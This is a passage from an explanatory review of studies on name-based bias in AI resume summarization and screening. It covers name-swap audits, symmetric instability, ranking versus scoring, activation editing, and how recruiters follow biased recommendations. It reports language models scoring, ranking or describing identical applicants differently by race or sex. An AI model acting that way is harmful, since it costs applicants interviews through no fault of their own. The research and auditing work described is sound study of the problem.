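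On average, names changed very little. Summary length differed between groups by less than one word, and positivity by less than 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. The researchers then looked at extreme cases. They scored the agency in the fourth sentence of each summary from 0 to 1 and compared the two runs for each name. For Gemma, the two scores differed by more than 0.169 in only 5% of these comparisons. If names had no effect, changing the name would also produce a difference that large about 5% of the time. Between an Asian man's name and a white woman's, it happened almost 10% of the time, or 1.93 times the rate for reruns. The highest ratios for the other models were 1.76 for Llama, 1.51 for Qwen and 1.06 for GPT-4o mini.

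GPT-4o mini's ratio was low because its wording varied so much from run to run that changing the name added little further variation. When the name stayed the same, its two runs received identical agency scores only 28% of the time, compared with 77% for Gemma.

It is also unclear how much the extreme cases would matter to a reader. In one of the paper's examples, Llama summarized the same experience for a chief executive's job under two names. Under a Black man's name, the fourth sentence mentioned "staff management, organizational development, and fiscal accountability" and scored 0.90 for agency. Under an Asian woman's name, it mentioned "the ability to direct staff" and work with the board, and scored 0.08. A recruiter might see no difference in quality. The subjectivity measure is even cruder. In another pair, a sentence scored 0 in one version and 1 in the other, which added that certain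 duties were "key responsibilities of the role".

Nghiem and colleagues conclude that the factual sentences are largely stable and that the problem is in the evaluative one. They call the factual sentences stable because the resume usually supports them and because the mix of analytical, managerial, technical and social tasks hardly changes with the name. But a summary could replace one true managerial task with another and still pass both checks. They also measured how many words two summaries share. In all four models, the third sentence, which is factual, changed with the name at least as much as the fourth, which is evaluative. Some of the facts a summary includes may well depend on the name.

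### Directional bias and symmetric instability

The extreme differences in agency occurred about equally often in each direction. Suppose two AI tools each give four resumes a score out of 10, once under the name Claire and once under the name Keisha, and the recruiter interviews anyone who scores 7 or more.

| Resume | Tool A, Claire | Tool A, Keisha | Tool B, Claire | Tool B, Keisha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
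| 1 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Average | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Interviews | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Tool A has a directional bias. It takes a point off every resume with Keisha's name, which loses her an interview. With tool B, the two women have the same average score and the same number of interviews, but changing the name reverses all four decisions. Nghiem and colleagues call this symmetric instability.

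Tool B will pass a paired t-test or an audit that compares averages or interview rates, because the differences cancel out. In a correspondence study, it would produce many pairs with different outcomes but no overall gap, which would make any directional bias elsewhere in the process harder to detect.

Scoring a resume more than once under the same name shows whether tool B discriminates. If the first resume always gets 8 under Claire's name and 6 under Keisha's, the name determines the score, even though neither group loses overall. If its score under Claire's name varies between 8 and 6 from run to run, the tool is arbitrary toward everybody and the name doesn't cause the difference.

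To see whether the differences in wording would affect hiring, the researchers had two models, GPT-4o mini and Gemma, act as hiring managers and rate each applicant's fit for the job from 1 to 10. The models read the resume, the full summary, or only its fourth sentence, for 5,000 groups of eight names. The table shows the results for summaries that Gemma wrote. The last column gives the chance that two of the eight names fall on different sides of a pass mark of 6.

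| Judge | What it read | Average gap between highest and lowest of eight scores | Groups with a gap of 2 or more | Chance that two names get different results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Resume | 0.53 | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | Fourth sentence | 0.74 | 14.0% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | Full summary | 0.47 | 5.9% | 4.4% |
| Gemma | Resume | 0.35 | 8.1% | 2.9% |
| Gemma | Fourth sentence | 0.71 | 20.6% | 10.2% |
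| Gemma | Full summary | 0.42 | 8.3% | 4.4% |

Scores based on the resumes showed a small directional bias. With GPT-4o mini as judge, white men averaged lowest, at 5.50, and Black and Hispanic women highest, at 5.66. When the same judge read only the summary's fourth sentence, the averages for all eight groups were within 0.04 of each other, and when it read the full summary, they were within 0.02. The researchers conclude that summarizing removes directional bias and replaces it with symmetric instability.

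### Does summarizing really remove the bias?

There is a simpler explanation for the first half of that conclusion. The resumes had the applicant's name on the first line, and the summaries had almost no names. The eight resumes in a group were otherwise identical, so only the name could have caused a consistent difference between their scores. The judges had no name to read in the other two conditions, so removing the name could have removed the bias by itself, even without summarizing.

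One more condition, with the name printed above each summary, would have distinguished between the two explanations. It would also have been closer to real hiring, where recruiters normally see whose AI summary they are reading. Without it, the experiment gives no reason to expect less bias from a recruiter who sees both the name and the summary.

Some bias remained. For the fourth sentence of Gemma's summaries, differences between groups were still statistically significant in five of six tests, but they were only a few hundredths of a point, which hardly matters. Two of those five tests used GPT-4o mini as the judge, although the paper's text reports no significant differences for that judge.

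The second half of the conclusion has a different problem, which is that we can't tell how much of the 0.74-point gap is due to names. The eight summaries in a group came from eight separate runs of the model. Eight runs under a single name would also have produced different summaries and therefore different scores, but the paper doesn't report how much scores vary when the name stays the same. A good deal of the gap may be noise. In the analysis of wording, running the same name twice produced an extreme difference in only about 20% of all groups, but in 72% to 88% of the groups where a name swap had also produced one.

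The scores are also least stable when the judge reads only one evaluative sentence, which few recruiters will do. With the full summary, the scores were about as stable as with the resume, slightly more so for one judge and slightly less for the other. But among the tenth of groups in which the agency of the fourth sentence varied most, GPT-4o mini's scores differed by 2 points or more in 15.2% of groups when it read the full summary, compared with 7.2% when it read the resume. A slanted last sentence evidently can affect the score a model gives even when the facts are right above it. People may be more easily swayed by such a sentence, or may skip it.

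Even the part that exceeds the noise may not be due to race or sex. Nghiem and colleagues gave men and women of the same racial group the same last name, so a swap within a group changed one word and a swap between groups changed two. They found more extreme differences between groups than within them and took this as a sign that the demographic contrast matters, but changing more text could equally explain it. They ruled out the length of the name as a cause, but did not compare two names of the same race and sex, such as two white men's names, the comparison that changed the conclusion about shortlists.

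The study supports the conclusion that, in three fairly small open models from 2024, changing the name changes the wording of a summary somewhat more often than a rerun does, but in no consistent direction. This doesn't contradict Rickman, who found a consistent direction in an earlier version of Gemma but used different material. In Rickman's care records, the person's sex appeared in nearly every sentence, not just in a name at the top.

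### Removing the name first

To keep names from affecting a summary, an employer can remove them before the model reads the resume, as Ashby and Employ say their software does. If the removal works, the model reads the same text for Claire and Keisha, and any difference between their summaries is random.

Telling a model to leave the name out of a summary doesn't necessarily stop the name from affecting the wording. Nghiem and colleagues gave models this instruction, and the models followed it almost perfectly, but the wording from three of the models still varied with the name. PageUp's instruction to ignore gender, race and ethnicity is stronger, but a recruiter can't tell from a nameless summary whether the name influenced it.

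Removing names also works better for matched resumes than for real ones, which contain other clues to ethnicity and sex. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models resumes written for Singapore, without names. The models could infer ethnicity from the languages an applicant spoke, and sex from hobbies and activities. They favored resumes with markers associated with Chinese and Caucasian men.

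Deleting the languages from a resume as well as the name isn't enough to hide an applicant's ethnic background. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote resumes for jobs in Sydney, listed English as the only language on each, and added a passage on activities and interests that pointed to one of five ethnic backgrounds. Nine models identified the intended background 75.7% of the time. They were always right when the passage was explicit, and right between 9% and 69% of the time when it was subtle, depending on the model.

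But recognizing a background didn't lead the models to use it. When they scored the resumes out of 100, any general difference between minority and Anglo applicants was below 0.13 points. Chen and Xiao found a large apparent gap when they made the models choose between two resumes, but most of the models called nearly every pair a tie when allowed to. Tan and colleagues also compared resumes two at a time in one of their two methods, so the format might explain some of the disagreement between the studies. The two studies also used different models and resumes from different countries.

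The way applicants describe themselves can affect a summary more than their names do. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), five models wrote short recommendations for the same candidates presented as men and as women. The models used more adjectives of warmth for women and more adjectives of agency for men. But the researchers had also put different descriptions into the resumes, such as "empathetic" for women and "decisive" for men. On 300 of the resumes, they then varied the descriptions and the candidate's gender separately. The recommendations mostly followed the descriptions, and the name, title and pronouns rarely had a significant effect.

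The same experiment shows that a score can be biased even when the text is harmless. When Keita and colleagues told four models to act as an ordinary recruiter, three suggested a higher salary if the description had a man's name, title and pronouns, even though it was otherwise the same.

A name swap can't test how a model treats other signs of race or gender, such as a women's chess club or a degree from a historically Black college. If the software strips out names, the swap will show no difference beyond noise, however the model treats those details. The tester has to vary them too. Seshadri and colleagues added awards, clubs and volunteering that a model had written to suit each group. Changing a white applicant to a Black one this way raised the share of resumes that dropped off the shortlist by 16 percentage points more than changing the name alone. For the reverse change, the difference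 was 3 points. Such additions may differ in quality as well as in what they signal, so the comparison is no longer exact.

Removing details such as a person's sex is hardly practical for some documents. The care records that Rickman studied use "he" or "she" throughout, and a social worker may need to know the person's sex to arrange the right care.

### Running the model again

Nghiem and colleagues suggest a check that requires no information about race or sex. The employer has the AI summarize each resume twice, with no changes between runs. If the two summaries differ by an unusual amount, a person reads the resume itself. The researchers estimate that this check would flag about three-quarters of the name-sensitive cases, since most of them were also unstable on a rerun.

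An employer who ran one rerun per applicant would catch far fewer of these cases. The researchers counted a group as unstable if a rerun made an extreme difference under any of its eight names, but a real applicant has only one name. They set the threshold for an extreme difference so that 5% of reruns exceed it, which means one rerun per applicant flags about 5% of applicants. For agency, 26% to 29% of groups contained an extreme difference between two names, so flagging 5% of cases can find at most about a fifth of them. Further reruns would find more, but would also give the recruiter more resumes to read.

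The two kinds of instability also overlap partly because they are measured on the same summaries. If one of the sixteen summaries in a group is odd, it will differ from the other summary under the same name and from the summaries under other names, so the group counts as unstable in both respects. The researchers would need fresh runs to find out how well a rerun predicts the effect of a name.

Even a perfect rerun check would detect only inconsistent scores. If a model takes a point off for Keisha's name every time, the second score will match the first, and her application will pass the check.

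## What audits of AI resume ranking have found

Scores and rankings are easier to compare than summaries because the tester only has to check whether Claire's number is higher than Keisha's, lower or the same, not judge which summary is more flattering. Several research teams have made this comparison thousands of times per model. Most found that names affect the result, but they disagree about which group benefits.

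### Similarity scores and prompted scores

Some software ranks resumes with an embedding model, comparing each resume's list of numbers with the job posting's. The software scales each list so that the squares of its numbers add up to 1. It then multiplies each number in the resume's list (r) by the matching number in the posting's list (d) and adds up the products:

similarity = r₁d₁ + r₂d₂ + … + rₖdₖ

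This is the cosine similarity, which equals 1 when the two lists are identical. Real lists are very long, but two numbers are enough to show how a name can change the similarity. Suppose the payroll posting becomes (0.6, 0.8) and the resume with Claire's name becomes (0.8, 0.6). The similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.960. With Keisha's name, the same resume becomes (0.804, 0.595), and the similarity falls to 0.958. Three other people have applied, and the recruiter reads the top three resumes.

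| Place | If the name is Claire | If the name is Keisha |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Applicant A, 0.971 | Applicant A, 0.971 |
| 2 | Applicant B, 0.965 | Applicant B, 0.965 |
| 3 | Claire, 0.960 | Applicant C, 0.959 |
| 4 | Applicant C, 0.959 | Keisha, 0.958 |

The recruiter reads Claire's resume and not Keisha's because their scores differ by 0.002. If applicant C had scored 0.940, the name would have made no difference. Real scores can be just as close together. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, found that resumes from the right occupation scored only 0.0437 higher on average than resumes from the wrong one.

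The other common method is to prompt a language model. The software gives it the posting and the resume and asks in plain words for a score, a yes or no, or the best of several candidates. Cutoffs matter here too, because if the recruiter opens every application that scores at least 4 out of 5, a name hurts the applicant only when it lowers the score below 4.

### Fourteen models and one-word answers

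*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), the audit with the newest models, used prompting. The researchers wrote four pairs of invented applicants for each of about 6,000 real postings for entry-level jobs. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black one. Each prompt gave the model one applicant, along with the employer's name, the job title, the place and the date, and required a "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone screen. Each of 14 models judged 24,024 pairs. The researchers then compared men's and women's names in the same way for 13 of the models.

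The table shows seven of the models. A positive gap favors white or men's names, and a negative gap favors Black or women's names.

| Model | Released | Yes answers in race test | Yes to white name only | Yes to Black name only | Race gap (points) | Sex gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | May 2023 | 91% | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 48% | 381 | 527 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
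| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 | −0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | March 2026 | 78% | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | +0.11 |
| Gemma 4 31B | March 2026 | 53% | 193 | 354 | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | 511 | 895 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, was the only one to favor white names and men's names. All 13 later models leaned toward Black names, and for seven of them the gap remained statistically significant after correcting for testing 14 models. Ten of the 12 later models in the sex comparison favored women, Claude 3 Haiku by as much as 5.8 points. GPT-5.4 mini had no detectable gap by race or sex, and the audit was large enough to rule out a racial gap of much more than half a point.

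GPT-3.5's racial gap of about 2 points is practically the same as Kline and colleagues' main estimate for real employers, 2.1 points. Gao and colleagues say that GPT-3.5's gap is larger, but they give the employers' gap as 1.6 points. The comparison doesn't mean much either way, because GPT-3.5 passed 91% of applicants. At that rate, a 2-point gap means that it rejected about 10% of applicants with Black names and 8% of those with white names. A hospital with 300 applicants and time to read 30 resumes would need the model to pass only one in ten, and it's hard to say how large the gap would be then.

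GPT-oss-120b treated the two applicants differently in 2,803 pairs, twice as many as GPT-3.5, but the splits went almost equally in both directions. That could be symmetric instability or run-to-run noise, and Gao and colleagues did no reruns that would distinguish the two. They set the models to always choose the most likely answer and assumed the decisions were repeatable, but Nghiem and colleagues' reruns suggest that this assumption is unsafe. Oddly, GPT-oss-120b's yes rate was 13% in the race comparison and 45% in the sex comparison, even though both used the same prompt and profiles built in much the same way.

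### When white names came out ahead

Two years earlier, Wilson and Caliskan had reached nearly the opposite result with embedding models. They put 80 different names on each of 554 resumes from a public collection, always with the last name Williams, and compared them with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations. For each description they took the most similar tenth of the resumes and tested whether each group had its fair share of places. White names had significantly more than their share in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%. Men's names were ahead in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. (The paper describes 27 tests for race, three models times nine occupations, but 8.6% of 27 isn't a whole number, so the race figures must come from some other number of tests or contain an error.)

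These percentages are easy to misread. In their Brookings Institution summary, *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) write that Black men's names "were selected 0% of the time" when compared with white men's. The 0% is the share of tests in which Black men's names were favored. It doesn't measure how many Black men made the shortlist, and a test can be statistically significant even when the difference in shortlist places is small.

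The choice of names mattered even more. Wilson and Caliskan first used white names that were about 5.5 times as common in a huge collection of text as the Black men's names, to reflect the sizes of the two populations. When they used white names that were as rare as the Black names, the result reversed, with Black names ahead in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%. The models may therefore have been responding to how familiar a name was. Testing whether a model reacts to race itself requires the second set of names, though the first is arguably fairer because real white applicants tend to have more common names, and an applicant who loses a place because her name is rare is still harmed. Even the second set is only roughly matched, because it includes names such as Virginia and Kenya, which are also places, so counts of those words in text include uses that don't refer to people.

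Seshadri and colleagues had the same problem with embedding models. Swapping two names from the same group changed the shortlists about as much as swapping names from different groups.

### Real applications for teaching jobs

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues tested prompted models on real applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district. They obtained the applications through a public records request and used the 801 that included both a resume and a recorded interview. They removed names, titles, pronouns, colleges and remarks such as a mention of a husband, then made eight versions of each application, one for each sex in each of four racial groups. The models read the job posting, resume and interview transcript, wrote a summary, and rated the applicant from 1 ("definitely would not hire") to 5.

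The models rated women somewhat higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants somewhat higher than white ones. The published paper's supplement, which covers 11 models, reports differences of a few percentage points in hiring rates, with the largest gaps at the strictest cutoffs. It also reports variation of around half a point between runs on the same application, so the effect of a name shows up only in averages over many applicants. With GPT-3.5, the pattern stayed much the same when the researchers reworded the prompt, left out the interviews, moved the job to a mostly white district in West Virginia, or told the model to follow federal guidance on discrimination.

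The published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), hypothesizes that post-training may overcorrect for bias. Post-training is the further training developers use to make a model behave well after it has learned from a vast amount of text, and part of it aims to correct bias. Gao and colleagues explain their results similarly, as a change between generations of models. The hypothesis would also explain why Wilson and Caliskan got a different result, since they used embedding models built on a base model that had only learned to predict text. None of these studies compared one model before and after post-training, which would test the hypothesis directly.

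### One model, several answers

A model's age can't fully explain why audits disagree, because they disagree even about GPT-3.5. Gao and colleagues found that it favored white people and men, while Gaebler and colleagues, using a version from January 2024, found that it favored women and minorities. In Keita and colleagues' salary test, GPT-3.5 suggested salaries 1.0% to 1.4% higher for men. Keita and colleagues describe *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) as an audit of about 361,000 resumes that included GPT-3.5. In VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, An, Huang and colleagues report that leading models scored women higher but Black men lower than equally qualified applicants. If a model favors Black women and penalizes Black men, an audit that reports only average scores for Black and white applicants could find no racial gap.

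OpenAI changed GPT-3.5 several times, so some of this may be due to different versions. The audits also gave the model different material. Gao and colleagues used short invented profiles, in which the name is a large part of the text, while Gaebler and colleagues used long, real applications. Length can matter, at least for embedding models. When Wilson and Caliskan cut each resume to a name and a job title, the share of tests with a significant difference between men and women rose from 63% to 85%. Invented profiles make a cleaner comparison because nothing in them contradicts the new name. Real applications show how a model responds to the material employers receive, but only after the tester has removed much of it.

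Audits also differ in what they change along with the name. Keita and colleagues' male and female versions differed in their descriptions as well as in name, title and pronouns. When GPT-4o mini played an ordinary recruiter, it suggested a salary 0.6% higher for the full male version than for the full female version. Changing only the name, title and pronouns from female to male lowered the salary by 0.4%, a difference that chance could explain. For three other models, the same change raised it by 1.2% to 1.5%. A tester who compared only the full versions would have concluded that GPT-4o mini favors men, even though the descriptions accounted for all of the increase.

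Results also depend on what the tester asks the model to do. One of the three models that suggested higher salaries under a man's name was from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but a DeepSeek model in Gao and colleagues' audit returned a yes for women more often, by 2.1 points. These may be different versions, but a single model could invite more women and still suggest lower salaries for them.

*JobFair* (Wang and Wu, 2024) found that seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry, most of all in healthcare. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study of job and resume matching by Iso et al. as finding that recent models show less bias by sex and race. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) cites the same study as finding bias by educational background, which swapping names can't detect.

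### Scoring one applicant or comparing several

*FAIRE* (Wen, Patil and colleagues, 2025) tested the same models on both scoring and ranking. In the scoring test, the model scored each resume separately on five qualities, such as relevant skills and cultural fit. In the ranking test, it ranked five resumes at a time, one from each of five racial groups.

When GPT-4o mini scored resumes one at a time, the average scores for the five groups were almost the same, between 4.38 and 4.43. When it ranked the resumes, Black applicants had an average place of 1.7 out of 5, where 1 is best, and Native American applicants had an average of 4.3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average scores were nearly as close together, from 4.29 to 4.36, but it ranked white applicants clearly best, with an average place of 2.0.

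A ranking forces the model to separate applicants whom it would otherwise score the same, so even a slight preference can decide every comparison. Ranking may well be the right test for software that produces a ranking, but the five resumes in each group came from different original resumes, so they were less closely matched than Claire's and Keisha's. The order in which the model reads the resumes can also affect the result. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites a preregistered audit by Vohra and Ravikiran, covering hiring, lending and medical triage, in which ties and preferences for a position in the list were about as large as the demographic effects. A tester therefore has to run each comparison in every order, or at least shuffle the order, and let the model declare a tie. The model may still not use that option, since *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman and Shen,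 2026) found that models don't reliably decline to choose between equally qualified candidates.

The scoring test has a different weakness, which is that it compares each group's score with that of the original, unaltered resume instead of with other groups' scores. Wen and colleagues concluded that Llama 3.3 was the most biased model because it scored Asian applicants 0.36 lower than the original. But it scored every group lower, including white applicants by 0.30, and the groups differed from each other by at most 0.10. The difference between groups was three times as large with GPT-4o, which favored Asian applicants.

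*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) reports the same kind of effect for names. One Gemini model scored a weak resume lower with any name, male or female, than with no name, and one Claude model scored a strong resume higher with any name. A score gap between resumes with and without names may only show how the model reacts to names in general, so testers have to compare one group's names with another's to find discrimination.

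### Adding the employer's own words

Most audits use much simpler prompts than an employer would. Karvonen and Marks tested whether this affects the results. They gave models information technology resumes, varied the names, and always told the models not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, the gaps between groups were close to zero. They then added the name and location of a real company, such as Meta or General Motors, and a description of its culture from its careers page.

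The gaps in interview rates returned. For Mistral Small, the gap between Black and white applicants grew from 2 percentage points to 11, in favor of Black applicants. For GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was between 6 and 9 points with Meta's description. The largest gap in any setting, averaged over four wordings of the anti-bias instruction, was about 12 points. Every clear gap favored Black applicants over white applicants or women over men.

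Careers pages often praise diversity, which could explain the direction of the gaps. The researchers removed all such phrases from Meta's description, but the gaps stayed about the same size. Asking the models to reason in writing before they answered removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An employer who tests the software with one prompt and later edits the job details may therefore be using an untested system. The prompts in the study were not entirely realistic, because they left out a full job description.

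Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 resumes for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's race or sex, and found that its written reasoning never mentioned either. A recruiter who opens a panel that explains an applicant's category therefore probably wouldn't learn that race or sex had affected it.

Their proposed fix changes the model's internal calculations. As a model reads, it represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, its activations. The researchers fed a model short texts about white and Black people and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, u, along which the model's activations vary with race. They did the same for sex. Then they found the midpoint between the groups along that direction, b, and moved every activation v to it:

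v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v·u is how far v lies along the direction. Suppose texts about white people average 3 and texts about Black people average 1, so b is 2. If Claire's resume is at 3.2 and Keisha's is at 0.9, the edit moves both to 2 and changes nothing else in the activations. The researchers made this edit for every piece of text at every layer of the model.

In the four open models the researchers tested, the edit reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every setting and usually to less than 1. It also worked when the names were removed and only the college suggested race, for example Howard University, which is historically Black, compared with Georgetown. This is good evidence that the models had been inferring race from the college, because the researchers had derived the direction from entirely different texts. The edit lowered scores on a standard test of general knowledge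 by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The researchers did not test whether the edited models still picked the best candidates. They also judged the edit by the gap in interview rates, which would miss decisions that still change with the name but cancel out. The edit requires access to the model's internals, which an employer who pays to use a closed model doesn't have, so the company that runs the model would have to make it.

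### From a model's gap to a hiring process

Gaebler and colleagues expect audit results to depend on the task and the pool of applicants, so they recommend a separate audit for each use. They also call their test conservative, because once software has removed the names, a name swap will miss any bias based on other details.

They checked how much removing names accomplishes. A simple statistical program could predict applicants' race and sex from the redacted applications almost as well as from the originals. Redaction also had little effect on the rates at which GPT-3.5 recommended real applicants from each group. This doesn't prove that the model was guessing applicants' race and acting on it, and a name swap can't show whether it was. The groups may have differed in experience or in how well they interviewed, and Chen and Xiao found that models could recognize an applicant's background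 without using it.

A well-run name swap establishes cause and effect at one step. If GLM-5.1 gives a yes to an additional 1.6% of applicants when their names are changed from white to Black, and nothing else changes, the names are the reason. Among 150 white applicants to one hospital, a gap of that size means two or three fewer yeses, which the hospital could never detect from its own records. If employers used the same model and prompt for a million white applicants, it would mean about 16,000 fewer. Kline and colleagues found that some companies favored men and others women, so the differences nearly canceled out across the labor market, but employers who share a model would all favor the same group.

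But those figures count how often a model stopped saying yes to applicants, and nobody knows how many of them lost interviews as a result. None of these audits tested a product that employers buy. That would require the vendor's cooperation, which the assessment company pymetrics once gave. Claire's hospital also uses a parser before the model and a list of weighted criteria with it, and either could shrink or widen the gap. A recruiter may then follow the model's answer, overrule it, or not scroll down far enough to see it.

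A model can also pass a name-swap test and still rank applicants badly. A model that gave every applicant the same score, for example, would always pass. Castleman and Shen gave models pairs of resumes in which one candidate was better qualified by design, and many of the models could not consistently pick that candidate.

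## How people use what the AI gives them

A biased ranking harms Keisha only if someone acts on it. The hospital's recruiter might invite everyone the software rates as a strong match, or might distrust the software and read every resume. Adherence is how closely a person's choices follow the AI's recommendations. The higher the adherence, the more the AI's bias affects applicants.

### Four responses to a biased recommendation

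Suppose 100 white and 100 Black applicants are equally qualified, and the AI recommends 50 of the white applicants and 40 of the Black ones. The table shows four things the recruiter might do.

| Recruiter's response | White applicants invited | Black applicants invited | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the AI and invites exactly the people it recommends | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Corrects the AI by adding 10 Black applicants it passed over | 50 | 50 | 0 |
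| Follows selectively, adding 10 white applicants but accepting every rejection of a Black applicant | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Overcorrects by adding 15 Black applicants | 50 | 55 | −5 |

Selective following can produce a gap even when the AI is fair. If the AI had recommended 50 applicants from each group, the third recruiter would have invited 60 white and 50 Black applicants.

Many recruiters probably copy the AI some of the time and use their own judgment the rest of the time. If a recruiter copies it in a share a of cases, whichever group the applicant belongs to, then

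final gap = a × (AI's gap) + (1 − a) × (recruiter's own gap)

Suppose the recruiter follows the AI in 80% of cases (a = 0.8) and the AI's gap is 10 points. The final gap is 8 points if the recruiter is unbiased, and 9 points if the recruiter's own gap would be 5 points. Copying the AI makes the result fairer when the recruiter is more biased than the AI. The formula doesn't cover selective following, where a depends on the applicant's group.

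### A simulated AI and 528 reviewers

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) measured how closely people follow racially biased recommendations. They recruited 575 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and got usable data from 528. Each participant did four tasks. In each, they read a job description and five resumes, and had four minutes to choose three candidates to interview.

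Four of the five candidates were about equally qualified. Two were white, and the other two were both Black, both Hispanic or both Asian, depending on the participant. The fifth was plainly unqualified, to check that participants were paying attention. All the names were men's, and the resumes also listed clubs, such as a Black Student Union for a Black candidate and a Student Union for a white one. Anyone who picked three qualified candidates had to take two from one group and one from the other, and the researchers recorded which group got two.

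The first task had no AI recommendations. The other three came in random order, with recommendations that the researchers had written and presented as an AI's. In one task, the supposed AI recommended one white candidate and one from the other group. In another, it was moderately biased, either at a level the researchers took from a test of three real embedding models or by the same amount in the opposite direction. In the remaining task, it recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

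The researchers dropped the tasks in which participants chose the unqualified candidate, and some early tasks in which a mistake had made the AI recommend candidates in the wrong proportions. That left 1,526 of the original 2,300 tasks. The table shows how often white candidates got two of the three places, for eight well-paid jobs, such as sales engineer, and eight low-paid ones, such as housekeeper.

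| Recommendations | Well-paid jobs: AI favors white candidates | Well-paid jobs: people favor white candidates | Badly paid jobs: AI favors white candidates | Badly paid jobs: people favor white candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Even | 50% | 48.8% | 50% | 53.7% |
| Moderate bias toward white candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Moderate bias toward the others | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
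| White candidates only | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| The others only | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

People followed the AI whichever group it favored, and to about the same degree whether the other candidates were Black, Hispanic or Asian. Their choices were statistically indistinguishable from the AI's when its bias was moderate, but they followed it a little less closely when the bias was extreme.

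The 90.4% is the share of tasks in which participants chose both white candidates, not the share of white candidates who got an interview. In the remaining tasks they chose only one, so about 95% of white candidates and 55% of the others got an interview. The gap is 40 points, and the largest gap the design allows is 50.

The table also lets us estimate roughly how often participants followed the AI. Suppose they copied it in a fraction *a* of tasks and otherwise chose as they had without it. For the well-paid jobs, 0.904 = *a* + (1 − *a*) × 0.493, so *a* is 0.81. The row in which the AI recommended only the other candidates also gives 0.81. For the badly paid jobs, the corresponding figures are 0.74 and 0.67. The same calculation for moderate bias in well-paid jobs gives slightly more than 1, which is impossible and shows how imprecise these estimates are.

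Participants also took an implicit association test, which used reaction times to measure how strongly they associated white people with high status. Some took it before choosing candidates and others afterward. Those who took it first chose Black and Hispanic candidates for well-paid jobs about 13% more often, and Asian candidates for badly paid jobs about 13% less often.

The 13% is only a trend, though the abstract presents it as a finding. The order of the tasks had a statistically significant effect on how choices varied between well-paid and badly paid jobs, but none of the individual comparisons was significant. Wilson and colleagues also don't report that the effect depended on what the AI recommended, so taking the test may have made people choose less stereotypically in general rather than made them resist a biased AI. People's scores on the test didn't predict their choices.

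Thinking poorly of the AI gave participants only limited protection from its bias. When it recommended only the non-white candidates for well-paid jobs, participants who later called its recommendations poor were still 44.6% less likely to favor white candidates than they had been without it. When the AI was extremely biased, participants who called its recommendations unimportant hardly changed their choices if the bias matched the stereotype that white people have good jobs and others have bad ones, but changed them a great deal if it contradicted the stereotype. Selective following predicts the opposite, although the researchers call this part of the analysis exploratory.

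### How far the result carries over to recruiters

The participants were not recruiters, and they most often reported "a small amount" of experience hiring and managing people. They received the same payment whomever they chose, so they lost nothing by copying the AI. The researchers chose the four-minute limit, which left about a minute for each qualified candidate, to resemble real screening. Recruiters might check the AI more carefully if they had more time, or less carefully if they had 300 applications.

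The forced choice probably matters more. A participant who saw no difference between four good candidates still had to leave one out, and following a recommendation is a reasonable way to break a tie. People may follow an AI much less when it recommends a candidate who is visibly worse. But the two applications in a matched-pair test are also equally qualified by design, so such a test may measure the AI's influence at its strongest.

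The task without AI came first, so practice or tiredness could explain a difference between it and the later tasks. This matters less for measuring the effect of biased recommendations, because they came in random order with even ones. For well-paid jobs, people favored white candidates 48.8% of the time with even recommendations and 90.4% of the time when the AI recommended only white candidates.

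The finding that people chose evenly without AI calls for more caution, because the clubs made race obvious and participants who noticed may have taken care to be fair. The employers that Kline and colleagues studied didn't know about the study, and they favored white names.

Participants saw the full resumes next to the recommendations, so they could check whether the AI had passed over a good candidate, but they mostly didn't act on what they saw. Someone who reads only an AI summary can't make that check, though a summary may also influence the reader less than a recommendation does. The experiment can't show which effect is larger.

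### Professionals who mostly ignored the advice

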